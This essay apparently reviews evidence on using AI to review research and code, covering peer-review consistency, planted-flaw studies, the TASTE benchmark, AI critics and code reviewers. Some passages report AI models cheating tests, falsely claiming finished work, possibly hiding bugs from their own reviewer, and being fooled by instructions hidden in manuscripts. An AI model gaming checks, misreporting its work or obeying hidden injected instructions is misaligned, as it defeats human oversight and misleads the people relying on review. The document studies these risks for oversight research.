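The slowest step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Formal verification would not have helped with either check. Generating more solutions would mostly have given the specialists more checking to do.

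A higher share of valid submissions does not necessarily reduce reviewers' workload. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many junk security reports during 2025 that they closed their reward scheme in February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the project, junk was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and maintainers confirmed 15–16% of them as real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and *High-Quality Chaos* predicted that the overload on maintainers would get worse.

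### When the item under review is a warning

Accepting a warning means acting on it. Investigating a false warning may waste only an afternoon, but the danger remains if a true one is rejected. If acting on a true warning gains B and acting on a false one loses C, people should act on any warning whose probability of being true exceeds C/(B + C). When a missed security hole would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, that threshold is about 5%. A reviewer who demanded 76% precision in that case would ignore warnings that were well worth investigating.

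In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl's maintainers 45 vulnerability reports. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five of them (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others did not describe real bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

If maintainers had required high precision before reading such reports, they would have missed five real holes, all of low severity, but applying every recommendation unread would have introduced a new one. Whether to investigate a warning and whether to apply its recommended fix are separate decisions, and the second needs much higher precision.

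The same distinction matters for an overall safety assessment. Suppose an experiment suggests that a new model sabotages its own tests, but the evidence falls short of the usual standard for a research paper. If reviewers reject the finding and the company then releases the model, the company has in effect accepted the claim that the model is safe. A strict reviewer applying the precision-first rule would demand strong evidence for that claim too.

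### When the generator is optimised against the reviewer

The value of f depends on who writes the proposals, not only on the reviewer as assumed so far. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that automatic tests wrongly accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a more capable model had written them. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were more often correct when a stronger model had written them. These results are compatible because a stronger model also writes correct programs more often, and this higher base rate can outweigh the rise in f. Still, a laboratory cannot assume that f measured on one model's work will hold for the next model's.

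Training a generator on the reviewer's approval can raise f much further. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models that judge research favour flawed designs that look more specific, transparent or conventional. A generator rewarded by such a judge could learn to add those features whether or not the design is sound. If f in the worked example rose from 0.5% back to 5% while recall stayed at 30%, precision would fall from 76% to 24%. If f rose to 30%, equal to recall, the review would be no better than choosing proposals at random.

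Selecting the best of many proposals creates similar pressure without any training. A laboratory that takes only the highest-scoring proposal depends on the judge's precision at the top of the scale, and larger batches push the choice further towards the top. Iyengar shows that precision there can be higher or lower than the average among accepted proposals. It will be lower if the highest scores go mainly to proposals that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

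One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* tried to show with a counting argument how bad this could get. There are 2^10000 strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would actually work. A system that picked at random from the promising proposals would find a working one with probability 2^-100, which is practically zero. It would need another 100 bits of selection for truth, enough to halve the number of candidates 100 times, and selecting further for appearance could not provide them.

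A commenter asked whether so many bad proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher such as Christiano. The commenter guessed that longer study would reduce the number of persuasive proposals, from 2^300 in a training loop to 2^150 after five years of thought by Christiano. Even then, the bad ones would vastly outnumber the good ones. Wentworth argued similarly that being good is a complicated extra requirement on top of looking good, and that any such requirement shrinks the set of possible documents exponentially.

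Christiano replied that the argument also applies to human authors. It would mean that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of it is persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also objected that the argument's conclusion stays the same however good the evaluator is, until the evaluator is nearly perfect, which he thought was obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

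Christiano seems right to object that the number of possible bad proposals does not determine how often a particular system writes them. The commenter granted that truth-seeking people mostly stay within the small set of true ideas, and a system that imitates such people might do so too. The counting argument is much stronger against a system whose training rewards only approval, because that training does not favour a correct proposal over an equally persuasive wrong one. Real systems learn from both human writing and human approval, so the size of the problem is an empirical question.

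Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-generated research than in human research. One is that optimisation pressure could make errors harder to spot over time. Another is that AI agents make different mistakes from human colleagues, and some are hard to notice. For example, an experiment may reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. AI models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the test may be revealed by something much less obvious than a file name, which a reviewer would never think to check.

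The amount of AI-generated research may also lead people to review quickly and miss flaws they would otherwise catch. The other reasons are arguments that people cannot follow and errors that are correlated across many papers.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But they warn that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research. If agents begin to design the measures of success and reviewers accept a flawed one, the flaw would also spread to every later experiment that optimises for that measure.

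## How well experts and AI models judge research on their own

AI-assisted reviewers need to judge research better than both people working without AI and AI models working without people. The best evidence about people comes from conferences and journals that tested their own reviewers. Most of the useful evidence about models is from 2026, because models have improved so fast that older results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

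### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the two programme chairs of NeurIPS, the conference in Leike's example, had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached different verdicts on 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the programme.

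NeurIPS repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%) and that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. Leike gives a matching figure of 77% agreement in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* and calls it "incredibly high" given how little time reviewers spend on a paper.

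The 77% agreement between the NeurIPS committees in 2021 looks less impressive when compared with chance. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7% of the papers, the acceptance rate in that experiment, would both accept about 5% of them and both reject about 60%, so they would agree on 65%. The real committees therefore got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Leike compared the 77% with the 70–80% agreement among people who rate model answers for OpenAI. But chance agreement is 50% when people choose the better of two answers, so 77% would be a stronger result there than at NeurIPS.

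Leike's other figure, 94% agreement on the papers chosen for talks and other special presentations, is hardly evidence. One committee chose 29 such papers, the other chose 25, and they had three in common. Committees that picked about 3% of papers at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would leave out nearly every paper. Leike's limited claim that reviewers agree more often than they would by chance is still true.

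Some of the disagreement is harmless because many papers are borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite verdicts. Four papers that one committee had accepted had what the organisers considered a fatal flaw, and for two more, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

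Stricter standards would not have made the verdicts more consistent. Each committee rejected about 51% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had also rejected the papers they accepted but marked as borderline, this share would have risen to 63%. This suggests that reviewers agree less about which papers are best than about which are weak. It doesn't mean that strict committees accept worse papers, since the second committee would also have been stricter.

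Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in citations. Seven years after the 2014 conference, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with how often the accepted papers had been cited. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence more than soundness, so this is only modest evidence about correctness. Cortes and Lawrence also warned that consistency does not imply correctness, since two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly.

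### Planted flaws

Neither NeurIPS experiment had a ground truth. Researchers can create one by planting flaws in a manuscript, then count how many a reviewer reports. In a large study of this kind, 607 journal reviewers received medical manuscripts containing 14 types of methodological error and found about 27% of the errors, according to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1.

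Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to spot the same flaws. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of spotting each flaw, together they would spot 61% of the flaws on average. But if 27% of the flaws were obvious to everybody and the rest were too subtle for anybody, three reviewers would still find only 27%. Real panels presumably fall between these extremes.

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues gave the same manuscripts to 15 language models. The models might have seen material about those manuscripts in training, so the researchers added a second set, made from randomised trials published in 2026 and containing the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Гоменюк reports that the average share of errors found ranged from 53% for the weakest model to 99% for Opus 5.5, and that the slowest model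 took about 16 minutes per review.

The comparison has a few flaws, but the gap is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. A journal reviewer who has found two fatal errors may reasonably stop and recommend rejection, while a model will list everything it notices. Both grading models and the winning model come from Anthropic, although a fixed answer key leaves little room for favouritism. A model that objected to every part of a paper would also find most of the planted errors, so high flaw recall does not rule out low comment precision. All 14 types of error were known kinds of mistake, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that a whole field shares.

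### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

Reviewers of research proposals have to judge whether a project is worth doing before anyone has done it, so they have no correct answers to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from the Anthropic Fellows Program, uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers instead.

The team began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the programme, which runs four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team kept 45 questions, including some of its own, and had the model write 80 proposals for each. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by the model, left three proposals per question, or 135 in total.

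Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each first scored every proposal alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners could not raise the figure just by persuading each other.

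| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Guessing between two proposals would give 50%, so the researchers' first judgements were barely better than chance. Discussion did not help overall. Agreement rose only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, and the 68% comes from just 58 comparisons. Averaging two partners' first scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than cancel out random errors.

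Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. Somebody had misread the proposal in 17% of them, and somebody did not know about earlier work in 9%. Discussion can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which often only an experiment can settle. Another 21% came from people giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

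To get labels reliable enough to test models on, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where the same researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart after discussion. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

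Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the result matched the label 77% of the time. The match was 83% when they used only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but they could check only 50 of the 92 pairs this way. The pairs were selected for a clear preference, so the 77% doesn't measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. It also isn't directly comparable to the 77% at NeurIPS, where chance agreement was much higher.

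#### How the models did

Nineteen models predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. Fable 5 did best with 60%, Kimi K3 got 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Scores did not closely track general ability. Opus 5 got 51%, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released nine months earlier, got 56%.

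Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. This is slight evidence against Leike's guess that reasoning does not help with fuzzy tasks that have known answers, though the other models did not improve consistently.

The scores also depended on the instructions. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when it was asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of the researcher's opinion. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it had the scoring guide and examples of the researchers' earlier judgements, but models given such examples often relied on shortcuts, such as a particular researcher's preference for certain techniques. I would therefore not treat 60% as a firm limit, even for the models tested. The scores date from August 2026 and do not cover newer models such as Opus 5.5, which did well on planted errors two months later.

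Baig and colleagues identified two biases that explain some of the errors. One was position bias, in which swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points. The benchmark averages over both orders, but models more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

The other bias was towards proposals that answered the question more closely. The scoring guide told researchers and models to judge the ideas themselves, not how closely they addressed the question. Models still based 42% of their verdicts mainly on closeness to the question when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69% of different-question pairs right but only 31% of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There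 were only 18 same-question pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

#### Agreement is not correctness

Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so TASTE cannot show whether the researchers were right. A model would lose a point for correctly disagreeing with them and gain one for sharing their mistaken assumptions. The labels also depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels. Without the four proposals that appear most often, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8.

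In a separate blind trial, the team picked the best two of 40 proposals written by an earlier AI system and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues see this partly as evidence that models can write good proposals and partly as a limitation of reviewers who have at most 30 minutes for each proposal.

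### AI reviews of finished papers

Reviewing a finished paper involves both tasks, since the reviewer looks for errors and judges whether the work matters. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 manuscripts, came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

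*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with human reviews of the same manuscripts. Claude reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect, when GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews. When it also had the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs blind and also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

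Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where every paper sent for full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system checked five aspects of each paper in turn, could run code and search the literature, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no scores or recommendations to accept or reject.

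Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses and rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasised minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings.

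About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

#### Li's objections

Heng Li, a computational biologist, objected in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) that AI systems reason similarly, so an AI judge may prefer an AI review for the wrong reasons. He also argued that the former editors could not really judge the scientific depth of the comments because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. He accepted that models are good at spotting errors but thought that Brian and colleagues' test had little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

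There is some evidence that AI reviews resemble one another more than other reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) measures how similar reviews from ICLR 2026, another AI conference, are in the weaknesses and questions they raise. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.495, compared with 0.471 for the others. The difference is fairly small, and similar reviews are not necessarily wrong, but the result is consistent with the shared blind spots that Iyengar found among AI judges.

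King and Worthington anticipated part of Li's objection. They used a judge model from another company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a preference for AI prose, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They report that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. These precautions deal well with style, but models from different companies can still favor the same things, such as long and thorough lists. The main check on this came from only three editors.

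Li wrote that the answer to his question was "generally 'no'" if one asks authors or reviewers, and cited a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The AAAI-26 survey suggests the opposite, which Li attributes to authors there not having to answer the AI's comments point by point. That is plausible, since 30 minor comments are much more annoying if one has to reply to each. He found no study that had tested AI reviews in a normal cycle of review and response.

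The comparisons also don't measure how well reviewers make decisions like what to publish, which Leike's plan depends on. The Harvard service asked reviewers to help authors improve their papers rather than focus on whether a paper met a particular standard. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) takes the results as a limited demonstration that AI can give this kind of help, but thinks an accountable editor is still needed to decide what to publish.

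### When authors try to fool the reviewer

None of these comparisons used papers written to deceive an AI reviewer. An author can hide instructions in a manuscript to review it favourably, for instance in text that a model will read but a person would not notice. Ananya (2026) reported on this problem for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Hidden instructions are at least easy to recognise once somebody finds them.

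A paper can also mislead a model through its ordinary text. Ebadian and colleagues found that AI judges favour flawed designs that look more specific or conventional, and some AAAI-26 respondents worried that authors would start to write for the AI's preferences. An AI system trained or selected for a reviewer's approval could exploit those preferences far more systematically, so the 99% recall measured on errors planted in otherwise ordinary papers may not carry over to that system's work.

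### Why models find errors better than they choose directions

The same generation of models can find most planted errors and still do little better than chance on TASTE. This is partly because planted errors have exact answers, while TASTE's labels are opinions that other researchers share only about 77% of the time, so even excellent judgement might not score very high.

But the difference also appears when both kinds of flaw are known in advance. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 flaws in published papers, then used another model to judge how many the AAAI-26 system reported. The system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which concern how much the work matters. The stage that checked for significance had found 53%, so the system lost some valid objections while writing its final review.

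A likely reason is that some judgments can be checked against existing evidence, while others require prediction. A reviewer can find a biased method of assigning patients to treatments by comparing the paper with a known rule, and everything needed is in the paper or a textbook. To choose between two safety projects, a reviewer has to predict what experiments will show and whether the answer will matter for future AI systems. TASTE's researchers disagreed most often about predictions like these.

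Models also get less useful feedback on judging research directions than on finding errors. A developer can plant any number of errors and reward a model for finding them, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found. Past human judgments are a weak substitute, since NeurIPS reviewers' scores did not predict which accepted papers would be influential.

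Finally, models may recognize qualities that matter but weigh them poorly when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' judgments of novelty matched the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no positive relation to the models' own choices between proposals. Those choices closely followed the models' judgments of importance, which had little relation to the researchers' preferences. If this holds more widely, a reviewer might get more from asking a model whether an idea is new than from asking which of two projects to fund.

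## AI critics that point out flaws

Models are better at finding errors than at choosing research directions, so the most direct way to use them in review is as critics, with a person still giving the verdict. Most of the evidence comes from code, where people can often check whether a reported flaw is real by running the program.

### How a critic works

The simplest critic reads a request and a model's answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. The human reviewer keeps, edits or deletes each comment, adds comments on any flaws the critic missed, and gives the verdict.

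In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". An AI critic quoted this line and warned that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reviewer might never think of this, but can confirm it in seconds, since /safedir-private begins with the same characters. The critic also complained that the program could only read files, although the user had not asked to write to them, so the reviewer still has to judge which comments matter.

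Developers can train a critic to imitate critiques that people have written, or reward it for critiques that people rank highly. OpenAI used imitation in 2022 and rewards in 2024. Newer critics can search a whole codebase and run programs before they comment.

### Summaries with hidden flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories, news and encyclopedia articles. The summaries came from a model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people deliberately hiding a flaw. Half of the reviews came with eight critiques from the model, and the reviewer could copy any of them with a click.

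Reviewers who were shown critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Minor flaws increased most, but reviewers also found more major and critical ones. With critiques, they found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

A longer list of flaws could mean that reviewers accepted bad suggestions from the critic. The misleading summaries allowed a check on this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' comments valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. The task took a person about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the gains might not carry over to harder tasks.

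### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A critic can only help with flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect flaws that it didn't state. They had trained it both to estimate the probability that an answer was flawed and to describe the flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One used the model's probabilities, and the other used its critiques, with a person judging whether each flaw was real and how severe it was. If the probabilities lead to better choices, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

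The probabilities did better on summaries and on one type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones, so there was no sign that scaling would close it.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without locating one, so the gap between how well a model detects flaws and how well it describes them may not consist entirely of specific flaws it failed to mention. In code, critics can also catch bugs that classifiers miss. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether somebody had inserted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A laboratory could therefore use both classifiers and critics,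 and send work for closer reading when either flags a problem.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, and they could struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint was right. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid them to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that critiques could be checked against a known bug. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

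The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The models caught roughly 70–80% of the inserted bugs and the contractors caught far fewer, though McAleese and colleagues plot these rates without giving exact figures. They attribute the contractors' lower rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to limited knowledge of particular programming libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

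CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so most of the flaws they reported were ones CriticGPT had found.

It is less clear that a person and CriticGPT working together were better overall. On bugs that an earlier rater had found in ordinary ChatGPT code, contractors preferred the team's critiques to those of an unassisted person 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the same baseline 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

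CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", much of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers, but they suggest that critics can direct people to work that needs another look.

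In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques led to better verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computation, since they had generated many attempts to find convincing solutions but gave the contractors only one critique of each. A laboratory that picks the most convincing of many proposals would create the same imbalance unless it also used more computation for criticism.

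A critic trained on inserted flaws may also overlook types of flaw that were not inserted. The bugs inserted to train CriticGPT were harder to spot and more severe than those raters had found in ChatGPT's ordinary code, and CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### Trading invented bugs for missed ones

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that needs no further training. The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a passage, which commits it to finding a problem there. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes CriticGPT extend each of them with another quotation and comment. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from, and the program picks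 the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that produced critiques with between two and five quoted passages on average, and they used the setting that gave four for most of their results. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the model alone did at any setting. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting data and training a model separately for each setting.

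### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, works on real pull requests, whereas CriticGPT reviewed short, isolated pieces of code. Earlier AI reviewers were usually given the changed lines and at most a little of the surrounding code, so they could miss conflicts with other files. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code to check suspected problems. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

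Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to show comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If p is the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

The threshold for showing a comment is the threshold for acting on a warning, adjusted to include the time spent checking. Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30. If a serious bug would waste ten hours, a comment about it is worth showing at any probability above 7%. If a minor problem would waste 20 minutes, a comment about it is worth showing only if the probability is at least 90%. If checking the comment about the minor problem takes an hour, it is never worth showing.

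The value of a warning from an AI reviewer depends on whose losses are counted. A developer who wants to finish a feature may value a warning about a faulty safety test at a few minutes' work, but if the test helps decide whether to release a dangerous model, the warning's value could be enormous. People can instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems or as many as it can find, and they can change this setting for each project. OpenAI accepts many more false alarms in automated checks during training.

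The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues compare these rates because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to write bugs that its own review misses. They consider the rates similar enough to suggest that this hasn't happened. However, neither rate includes bugs that the reviewer misses, so the two could be similar even if the model had learned to hide some bugs.

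They also tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave the new reviewer different amounts of computation to find them again. It caught many of the severe ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports Leike's claim that checking is easier than producing. But with less computation, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, which is a reason not to reduce the computation spent reviewing AI-written work. The test can't be used to estimate how many bugs the reviewer misses overall, because it includes only problems that were already known.

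### What an edit proves

An edit shows that the author, or an agent working for them, considered a comment worth acting on. The comment may have identified a real bug, but the author may also have accepted a harmless suggestion to save time, or even made correct code incorrect.

The lack of an edit is just as ambiguous. In a talk, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right. An author who gave up sooner would have left the bug in place, and the correct comment would have counted as a failure in the edit rate. Even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

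Other developers and researchers use different measures. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied comments by three AI agents on open-source Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that they had fixed the problem. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that code suggested by people entered the codebase significantly more often than code suggested by AI agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports how often its engineers marked a finding as wrong.

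| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments that people resolved or said they had fixed | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led to an edit, human-written code | 53% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led to an edit, AI-written code | 46% |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | AI suggestions that entered the codebase | 16.6% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

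These figures come from different projects and tools, so they don't show that one reviewer is better than another. People can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or fix a problem without using the suggested code. Anthropic's figure may be low partly because an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can ignore it instead of marking it.

Cynthia and colleagues also looked at why people left comments unresolved. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had a reply. In the 470 discussions they analysed, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the author had designed the code that way on purpose. An AI reviewer with access to every file may still lack information about what the author intended.

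### Useful comments, missed bugs

In March 2026, Anthropic released a code review product that runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, tries to verify each bug, and ranks the verified ones by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since it began using the product. A person still decides whether to approve each change. The increase in comments does not show that fewer bugs get through, because nobody knows how many bugs the changes contained.

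In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured flaw recall using real bugs that developers later reported and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked AI reviewers to review that request. On 174 of these pull requests, the best systems found only about a third of the known bugs.

This is much lower than CriticGPT's catch rate for inserted bugs, but the tests are very different. These bugs had already got into the codebase, so any review they received had failed to stop them. The best systems also used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which were well behind the models available when the results appeared. Both found almost half of the high-severity bugs when they could criticise and revise their own reviews. This self-criticism improved flaw recall and the share of useful comments for every model tested, so a better method can sometimes improve both.

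An AI critic can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A comment could count as useful for suggesting better style or a way to handle an unusual input, even if it missed the known bug. Acceptance precision depends heavily on flaw recall. Rejecting 8.1% of the bad changes would improve the odds that an accepted change is sound by only about 9%, even with no false rejections, while rejecting a third of them would improve the odds by about 50%.

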